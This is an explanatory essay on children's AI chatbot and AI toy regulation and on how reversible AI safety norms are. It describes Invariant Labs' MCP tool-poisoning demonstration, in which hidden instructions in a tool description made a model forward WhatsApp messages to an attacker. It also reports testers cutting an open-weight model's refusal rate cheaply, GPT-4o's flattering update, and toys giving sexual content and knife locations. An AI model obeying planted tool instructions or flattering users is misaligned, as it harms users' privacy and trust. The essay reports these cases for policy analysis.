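On 13 October 2025, the California governor's office (2025) announced the state's first companion chatbot law, SB 243, along with a law on age signals. SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires companies to have a procedure for suicidal users and to say that a chatbot is artificial if people might be misled. When a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also take reasonable steps against sexual content and remind the user every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a breach can sue for at least $1,000.

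The words "when a company knows" repeated COPPA's main weakness, its actual-knowledge standard. California replaced that part of the law less than a year later through SB 1119, named Adam's Law after Adam Raine. The legislature passed the bill by votes of 39 to 0 and 64 to 4 (California State Senate, *A Victory for Children*). The governor signed it on 10 September 2026 as part of a package that also restricts teenagers' use of social media (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*).

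Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that, under the new approach, a company must either determine each user's age or give every user the protections meant for children, so not knowing a user's age is no longer an excuse. For apps, the age will mostly come from the phone. A separate law requires operating systems to ask for the user's age at set-up and pass each app one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. A company that receives a bracket counts as knowing the user's age range. For a chatbot in a web browser, asking users to type in their age will not be enough.

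According to *Protecting Kids Online in the AI Era* (Fazlullah, Grosshans and colleagues, 2026), the signal relies on the age a parent declares at set-up. If a child has an old phone that a parent set up as an adult's, the signal will identify the child as an adult to every app on it. Still, a parent sets up a phone only once, and an honest answer is more likely then than when a ten-year-old wants to join a particular service.

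Most of the other duties start on 1 July 2027. Companies will have to assess the risks to children before releasing a new chatbot, submit to independent audits and switch off long-term memory for children by default. According to the California State Senate, the defaults will also include time limits and a halt to notifications, and only a parent will be able to change them. A draft of the bill from June 2026 set the limits at one hour for a conversation and two hours a day. The duties also protect children who already use a chatbot, because they are not limited to new accounts.

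Eichen and Leong explain that when a company finds a credible and immediate risk that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm, it will have to alert a parent whose account is linked or else offer the child direct contact with a crisis line. The June draft would have required companies to notify the parent whenever there was a substantial risk of a wider range of harms. The higher threshold has a statistical justification. Suppose a million teenagers use a chatbot in a week and 0.15% of them, or 1,500, are planning suicide. Software that detects 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others will produce 1,350 correct alerts and about 5,000 false ones. Nearly four in five alerts to parents will be mistaken, and some teenagers will stop confiding in anyone.

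California revised its rule within eleven months, which shows that a rule can still be changed once a product is in wide use. COPPA's age limit, by contrast, has lasted 28 years. But lawsuits and a well-known death had created strong public pressure in California, and companies had not yet built much around the first version of the rule.

Other states have also passed laws quickly. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counted twelve such laws by September, three in force and nine due to take effect in 2027. All twelve require companies to disclose that the user is talking to AI and to have a procedure for responding to signs of self-harm. Most of the extra duties towards minors apply only if the company knows, or has reason to know, the user's age. Connecticut instead forbids companies to offer minors a companion that could foreseeably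 do certain kinds of harm, so compliance depends on how the companion is designed.

New York added a second law in October 2026. As LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, it bans twelve types of chatbot feature for minors, such as pretending to be human, from 1 January 2027. Companies will have had about two months to prepare, compared with the year Australia gave social media platforms.

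Congress has been slower. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that the Senate's side of the dispute over children's online safety includes measures on chatbots, and that several senators have called the House package "toothless". Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) describes a broader federal framework that two senators proposed in June. News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) covers a July bill that would ban romantic conversations with children. In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they assess companion chatbots' effects on children, an inquiry that can inform later action but creates no rules.

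Elsewhere, governments have mostly extended general laws to companions:

- **European Union:** The AI Act has banned AI that exploits children's vulnerabilities in seriously harmful ways since February 2025. In November 2025 the European Parliament called for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions, but its resolution is not binding.
- **Italy:** The data protection authority blocked Replika in February 2023, partly because it did not check ages, and fined its maker €5 million in 2025. The block came about two months after ChatGPT's release, and the authority needed no new law to impose it.
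- **Australia:** The minimum age of 16 for social media does not cover chatbots. Since March 2026, separate industry codes have required companion services to keep sexual and self-harm content from children.
- **China:** The internet regulator published draft rules in December 2025 for AI that imitates human personality. They proposed a guardian's consent before a minor could use emotional companionship services, and a human to take over when a user mentions suicide.

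### Toys, where the ban came early

The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested seven chatbot toys for its 2026 holiday report. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that two gave sexually explicit answers and told researchers where to find dangerous objects. One, a $120 stuffed panda, listed ten places to look for knives. The filters became less reliable as conversations went on, so a short check in a shop might have missed the problem.

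A sample of seven toys, two of which failed, is too small to estimate what share of toys are unsafe. Even if the group had picked the toys at random, the true share could be anywhere from about 4% to 71%. But the other five did not give such answers, which suggests that a toy maker can avoid this failure and that a laboratory could test for it. Underwriters Laboratories began by running the same kind of test on products that people feared would cause fires.

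New York's ban takes effect on 22 February 2027, 90 days after the governor signed it, so it does not apply to the 2026 holiday season. It covers the manufacture, distribution and sale of toy animals, dolls and robots that hold conversations over the internet, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day for each violation. Families can keep the toys they have, so many of those given at Christmas 2026 may still be in use after the ban starts, though their makers could alter or switch off the software.

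The sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, called the ban a pause to let experts study the effect on children, according to the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate*. Under an early text from the New York State Senate, officials would have to examine whether the toys are secure against data breaches and whether they push children to buy subscriptions. Laboratory tests can answer these questions while the ban is in force. It will be harder to learn whether a talking bear changes how a four-year-old plays with friends, because that harm appears only when children use the toy. Researchers could compare New York with states that still allow the toys, as they compared colleges with and without Facebook, provided someone measures children's development in all of these states from the start.

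Brookings' *Why AI toys shouldn't make the list this holiday season* (2026) argues that a good toy is "90% kid and 10% toy", leaving the child to supply the imagination. From what is known about play, it is reasonable to predict that AI toys will leave children less to imagine, but nobody has yet followed children who grew up with them.

Other legislators have considered similar rules. By June, the California Senate had passed a comparable bill and one in Maryland had failed, according to Pluribus News' *New York passes 5-year ban on AI toys*. The toynews-online.biz blog post *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (2026) reports that California will pause sales of chatbot toys for under-16s from 1 January 2027. The European Union's new toy safety regulation requires makers to consider risks to children's mental health, but it will not apply until August 2030.

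Retailers acted before any of these bans began. The same blog reports that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's moved to withdraw two of the tested toys. In December 2026 Amazon removed many more and introduced safety checks for new ones. *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store* (Ulanoff, 2026) compares these checks to the screening of fire extinguishers and life jackets. Large retailers can refuse to sell a product, much as insurers could refuse to cover a badly wired building. But they have less reason to keep doing so, because they do not pay for the harm as insurers paid for fires.

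| Product | Use around the time of the rule | American rule | Effect on products already in homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbots | More than half of working-age adults used generative AI (late 2025) | Duties on companies if the chatbot can act as a companion | Covers existing accounts |
| Companion apps | Between 12% and 52% of teenagers, depending on the definition (2025) | The same duties, with some features banned for minors | Covers existing accounts |
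| AI toys | No good national count, but probably few homes (2026) | Five-year ban on sale in New York | None |
| Voice assistants | About 35% of adults had a smart speaker (2026) | Mostly exempt from California's companion laws | None |

Only toys, the least common of the four, faced an outright ban. Low adoption is only part of the explanation, because legislators were also protecting very young children and toys already had a long history of safety rules. Still, a ban on chatbots for everyone under 18 would have taken a homework aid from more than half of teenagers. The exemption for voice assistants may come to cover fewer speakers even without a new law. It applies only if the assistant does not sustain a relationship with the user, and companies are now adding longer memory and open-ended conversation.

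### Objections to early limits

*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, ITIF, 2026) argues that states are copying failed social media rules, such as age verification and blanket bans, and may cut children off from useful tools. It favors parental controls, industry standards and safeguards against documented harms. The Business Council of New York State likewise said that its state's chatbot bill would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential technology (Bloomberg Government, *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*). California's governor gave a similar reason in 2025 for vetoing AB 1064, which would have kept minors from using any chatbot foreseeably capable of certain harms.

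Supporters reply that the newer laws restrict features and leave tutoring alone. Their text does, but Adam's Law also gives companies a reason to exclude children. A company that identifies minors and turns them away has to meet only the age-check requirements, not those for risk assessments, audits and parental controls. Character.AI had already barred under-18s from open-ended chat before the law existed. Excluding children may be the intended result for companion apps. If makers of general chatbots also excluded them, children would lose the tutors too, and the trials in Turkey and Nigeria suggest this could be a real loss when the tutor is well designed.

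Parental controls, Ambrose's alternative, work for families that use them. Judging by Snapchat's 2% uptake, most families probably won't turn them on, which supports California's approach of safe defaults that a parent can relax.

A second objection is that children will move to unregulated products, such as foreign apps or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without its maker's safeguards. Australia's early results could not settle whether this happens with social media. Switching is easier with companions than with social networks because a child does not have to persuade friends to move too, but one child's departure also puts no pressure on classmates to follow. No study has measured how many children switch after losing access to a companion app, though Character.AI's decision would have been a good opportunity for one.

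Adults also object to proving their age to use a tool for work. New York's law requires companies to offer at least one method that does not need a government document, and to delete the age data afterwards. California's phone signal would spare most adults a face scan, and a company can avoid age checks by giving every user the protections meant for children. Few makers of general chatbots are likely to choose that, because long-term memory would then be off by default for adults too. According to Fazlullah and colleagues, slightly more than half of American adults support age verification for AI, compared with six in ten for social media and games.

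Companies have tried to influence the rules while the rules are still new. OpenAI and Common Sense Media proposed a California ballot measure on chatbots in early 2026, then dropped it after other campaigners objected to bypassing the legislature. Google and Meta supported the law on age signals. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies have sought wording that would exempt some of their main products. Legislators need technical advice, but a narrow definition in an early law could be as hard to remove as COPPA's knowledge standard.

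The American Innovators Network told California legislators that compliance costs would fall disproportionately on start-ups. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. If even a fraction of these passed, a small company could face a dozen different sets of duties, whereas a large company can pay lawyers to follow them all. But while the evidence is this thin, differences between states are useful because they let researchers compare one rule with another, which would not be possible under a single federal rule.

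## What can still be changed in AI after release

One company runs the model in a home AI product, others connect it to email accounts and shops, and legislators set rules for them all. Some parts of this system are far easier to correct than anything in a 1960s car, but at least one cannot be recalled. The parts also differ in who bears the cost of changing them.

### Hosted models

Most people use a hosted model through an app or website. The model runs on its maker's computers, so the maker can change it for everyone at once. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April and finished about a day later. By contrast, five years after nearly all new American cars had frontal air bags, only 55% of the cars on the road had them.

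A quick correction helps only after somebody notices the fault. OpenAI's tests before release missed GPT-4o's flattery, but it was so blatant that users complained within days. If a subtler fault took 400 days to notice and one day to fix, it would affect people for 401 days. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default for longer than that, 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026).

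The maker of a hosted model can also cut off products that other companies have built on it. In November 2025 OpenAI suspended the toy company FoloToy after its teddy bear told testers where to find knives and discussed sex with them. Unlike a ban on sales, a suspension can affect toys already in homes. But families may lose a product they wanted to keep. In December 2024 Embodied, which made Moxie, an $800 robot companion for children, ran out of money and warned owners that their robots would stop working when its servers closed.

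### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o. Many users protested that they had lost a friend or a working partner. OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) explained that some paying users wanted more time to adapt their work and preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

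OpenAI had said GPT-5 reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT-4o, so it was bringing back a model it considered worse in this respect. GPT-4o was also the model Adam Raine had used. After the protest, paying users could choose GPT-4o again, but GPT-5 remained the default and everyone else stayed on it. In September OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could move a sensitive or emotional conversation to another model partway through, whichever model the user had picked.

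OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised plenty of notice, but users got about two weeks. The company said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That would be 800,000 people if it meant 0.1% of its 800 million weekly users. Only paying users could choose GPT-4o, so if 5% of users paid, about 2% of paying users still used it daily.

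Three studies of social media posts examined why people objected. Wu collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts. Among posts that gave a reason, 37% mentioned trust or an emotional bond and 28% said nothing else was an adequate replacement. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found signs of attachment in 27% of 1,482 posts. Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, examined 150 posts from the first two days and found attachment in 38% of the English posts and 78% of the Japanese posts.

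Naito argues that attachment can quickly shorten the time in which a company or regulator can still change a chatbot. The study counted expressions of attachment but did not test whether attached users were less willing to accept a change. Its sample, people who posted under a protest hashtag, also represents users poorly. OpenAI's actions are better evidence. Protest by a committed minority delayed the older model's withdrawal by 190 days but did not prevent it, and the new default stayed in place for most people throughout.

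Developers who build products on OpenAI's models usually get more time before a model is shut off, but they may lose more. *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (Digital Matters, 2026) reports that the shutdown included fine-tuned versions, which customers had trained further for their own purposes. OpenAI will remove GPT-4o from its developer service on 14 January 2027, according to *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (Digital Matters, 2026).

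A company can usually reverse its withdrawal of a hosted model. Caswell (2026), in *Where do old AI models go when they die?*, reports that companies almost never delete a retired model completely. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports that the campaign to bring back GPT-4o was still active in October 2026, when one supporter proposed that OpenAI publish the model for anyone to download. Publishing it would protect users from another withdrawal, but OpenAI could no longer correct the model for all of them.

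### Open-weight models

The maker of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but it cannot change or recall the copies people have already downloaded. In December 2023 Stanford researchers reported that a collection of images used to train Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, included child sexual abuse material. They urged websites to stop distributing versions of the model without added safeguards. The AI company Runway took down its copy in August 2024, but others soon offered the same files elsewhere.

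People can also remove a model's safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) describes a test of the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, a Chinese developer. For an estimated $4,400, testers cut its refusal rate from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%.

In July 2024 the US government saw no need yet to restrict open-weight models, Fortune (2024) reported. Waiting let people learn more about the risks, but regulators could not later recall the models released in the meantime. By March 2026 developers had made more than 100,000 adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models alone, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026).

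A report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China warns that American companies are coming to depend on Chinese open-weight models. The two committees' chairs compare these models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee called that equipment a threat in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

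In their foreword to the report, the chairs write that replacing AI models "can take months of work". They also write that removal "takes years", but there they are describing the general pattern of Huawei and ZTE. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, nonetheless summarises the report as warning that removing the models would take several years and cost taxpayers billions.

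The companies' own evidence also suggests that switching models takes months at most. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most of its other uses almost immediately (IANS, *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI*, 2026). Fortune (2026) quotes an expert who says companies are trying different models for different tasks rather than moving everything to Chinese ones. A company that already uses several models should find it easier to drop one.

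Both sides have an interest in how hard switching looks. The chairs are Republicans who want a national effort to build American open-weight models. The House Select Committee on China's press release, *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), says in its headline that China is trying to get American companies "addicted". DoorDash has reason to tell Congress that it could switch easily. Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026) quotes experts who call the inquiry political, but Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper and has its own interest in defending Chinese technology.

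A business that stops using a model ends its own dependence on it, but everyone else's copies stay in circulation. To stop, the business must also know that it is using the model. Anysphere built the main model in its coding tool, Cursor, on a model from China's Moonshot AI, and the public learned this only after an independent developer identified it. A parent who buys a talking toy is even less likely to find out which model it uses. The chairs propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models in a product, which would make it possible to trace products that use a faulty model.

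### How agents connect to accounts

Companies are turning chatbots into agents, which carry out tasks such as answering email by operating other software. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common set of rules for connecting AI systems to tools and accounts. OpenAI and Google adopted it within five months. A family's assistant might use it to handle email like this:

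1. The assistant's app connects to an MCP server, a program that gives access to the email account, and the two agree on a version of the protocol.
2. The server sends a list of its tools, such as "search messages" and "send message", with a description of each in ordinary language.
3. The model reads the descriptions. When a parent asks it to reply to the school, it picks a tool and fills in the details.
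4. The app passes the request to the server, which carries it out and returns the result for the model to read.

The first version of the protocol stated that apps should get the user's consent before an agent used a tool, but also that the protocol could not enforce this. It had no standard way for a server to check who was connecting or what they were allowed to do, so developers could invent their own method or leave it out. This probably made early adoption easier, as with many internet protocols, but it left safety to thousands of separate developers.

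In April 2025 Invariant Labs, a security company, demonstrated an attack called tool poisoning. Its researchers built a server with a tool that offered a random fact of the day, then changed the tool's description to include hidden instructions. The model followed them and sent the user's WhatsApp messages to the attacker through a separate, legitimate WhatsApp server. One unsafe server can therefore endanger the others. If an assistant uses ten servers and each has an independent 95% chance of being safe, the chance that all ten are safe is about 60%.

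Anthropic and other contributors added protections to the protocol as use grew. The March 2025 version included a sign-in method based on OAuth, an existing standard. The user signs in with the email company and approves limited access, and the assistant gets a digital pass instead of a password. The user can cancel the pass. The June version required apps to specify which server a pass was for, so that a malicious server could not obtain one and use it elsewhere. The November version added a way for an agent to request further permissions only when it needed them.

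Sign-in remained optional under these versions, and it does not stop tool poisoning, because the model still has to read text written by strangers. Improved rules also do not update older servers. Astrix, which sells security for such connections, examined more than 5,000 servers in 2025 and found that 53% relied on long-lived fixed keys, while only 8.5% used OAuth. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) warn that industry practice becomes the baseline where no mature safety standard exists.

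MCP is probably easier to repair than the internet's routing system, because a few companies make the most popular assistants. Those companies could refuse to connect to servers that lack proper sign-in, much as Gmail began to reject bulk email whose senders it could not verify. Server developers would pay for most of the work, and some families' old connections would stop working.

### A federal law that overrides the states

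In the United States, an act of Congress can override state law on the same subject, and how it does so matters a great deal for an early safety norm. Suppose Congress required chatbot companies to turn off long-term memory by default for children under 13. If the law set a minimum, California could keep its own rule for everyone under 18. If it set a single national standard, California's teenagers would lose that protection, while children under 13 in states with no rule would gain it. Congress could also bar states from regulating AI and set no standard of its own, which would leave no rule in place and prevent states from making one.

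Car safety law shows how federal override of state law can keep a weak standard in place. Under the 1966 Act, a state may not set a standard for new cars that differs from the federal one on the same aspect of performance, so no state could replace the ineffective seat belt chime of 1975 with a better one. But states could still require people to wear seat belts, and those laws saved lives much faster than new equipment had. The damage from a weak federal rule therefore depends partly on what states remain free to do.

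Congress has considered overriding state AI laws several times. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most of them as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In a December executive order, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked advisers to draft a federal law to replace many of them, with an exception for child safety. An executive order cannot itself override a state law. A House version of the Kids Online Safety Act from the same month would have overridden any state law that "relates to" its provisions. By early December 2026 Congress had not passed a general law overriding state AI rules.

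Supporters of an override argue that a chatbot works the same way in every state and that small companies cannot follow dozens of different laws. They add that if companies apply a large state's law everywhere, that state can in effect set rules for people who never voted for its legislators. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* describes the history each side relies on. Advocates of light regulation attribute the growth of online commerce to the policies that shielded the internet from regulation in the 1990s, while advocates of caution blame weak regulation of social media for harm to mental health and democracy.

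Opponents reply that states can correct their mistakes sooner, as California did with its chatbot law. A single national rule would also give companies one law to influence instead of many. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* cites the economist George Stigler's argument that firms with a lot at stake have more reason to influence rules than scattered consumers do.

A strong federal standard could protect children in states that would never pass their own, so the case against overriding state laws is weaker if Congress gets the rule right. Relying on Congress to do so is a considerable risk when there is so little evidence on children and chatbots. A federal minimum that an agency could revise would be less risky, though it would not give companies the uniform rules they want.

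### What the European Commission can order

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for companies that supply general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model and require the company to reduce a serious risk. It can order the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

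These powers also apply to models that were on the market before the duties began in August 2025, although their makers have until August 2027 to comply. This goes further than the American car standards, which did not apply to existing cars. A company that hosts its model could carry out an order for everyone in the European Union within days. The Commission could also stop the maker of an open-weight model from supplying it, but copies would remain on people's computers. The powers are only four months old, so there is little evidence yet of how quickly the Commission will act or whether companies will resist in court.

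The table ranks AI safety norms from easiest to hardest to reverse. The order is a judgement based on the cases above. A law with an expiry date or a protocol with strict enforcement would rank as easier to reverse.

| Norm | Who can change it | How fast | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a hosted model behaves | Its maker | About a day | Users and developers who relied on the old behaviour |
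| Whether a hosted model is available in the EU | Its maker, or the Commission by order | Days once the maker acts; the time needed for an order is unknown | The maker and its European users |
| Which model a business builds on | The business | From almost at once to about six months | The business |
| A state law on chatbots | The state legislature | Eleven months in California | Companies that had prepared for the old rule |
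| Sign-in rules for AI agents | The protocol's maintainers, then each server's developer | Months to write, probably years to spread | Server developers |
| A federal standard that overrides state law | Congress | Possibly decades, judging by COPPA | People in states that wanted a different rule |
| Safeguards in copies of an open-weight model | Whoever holds each copy | Never, if the holder refuses | People harmed by misuse |
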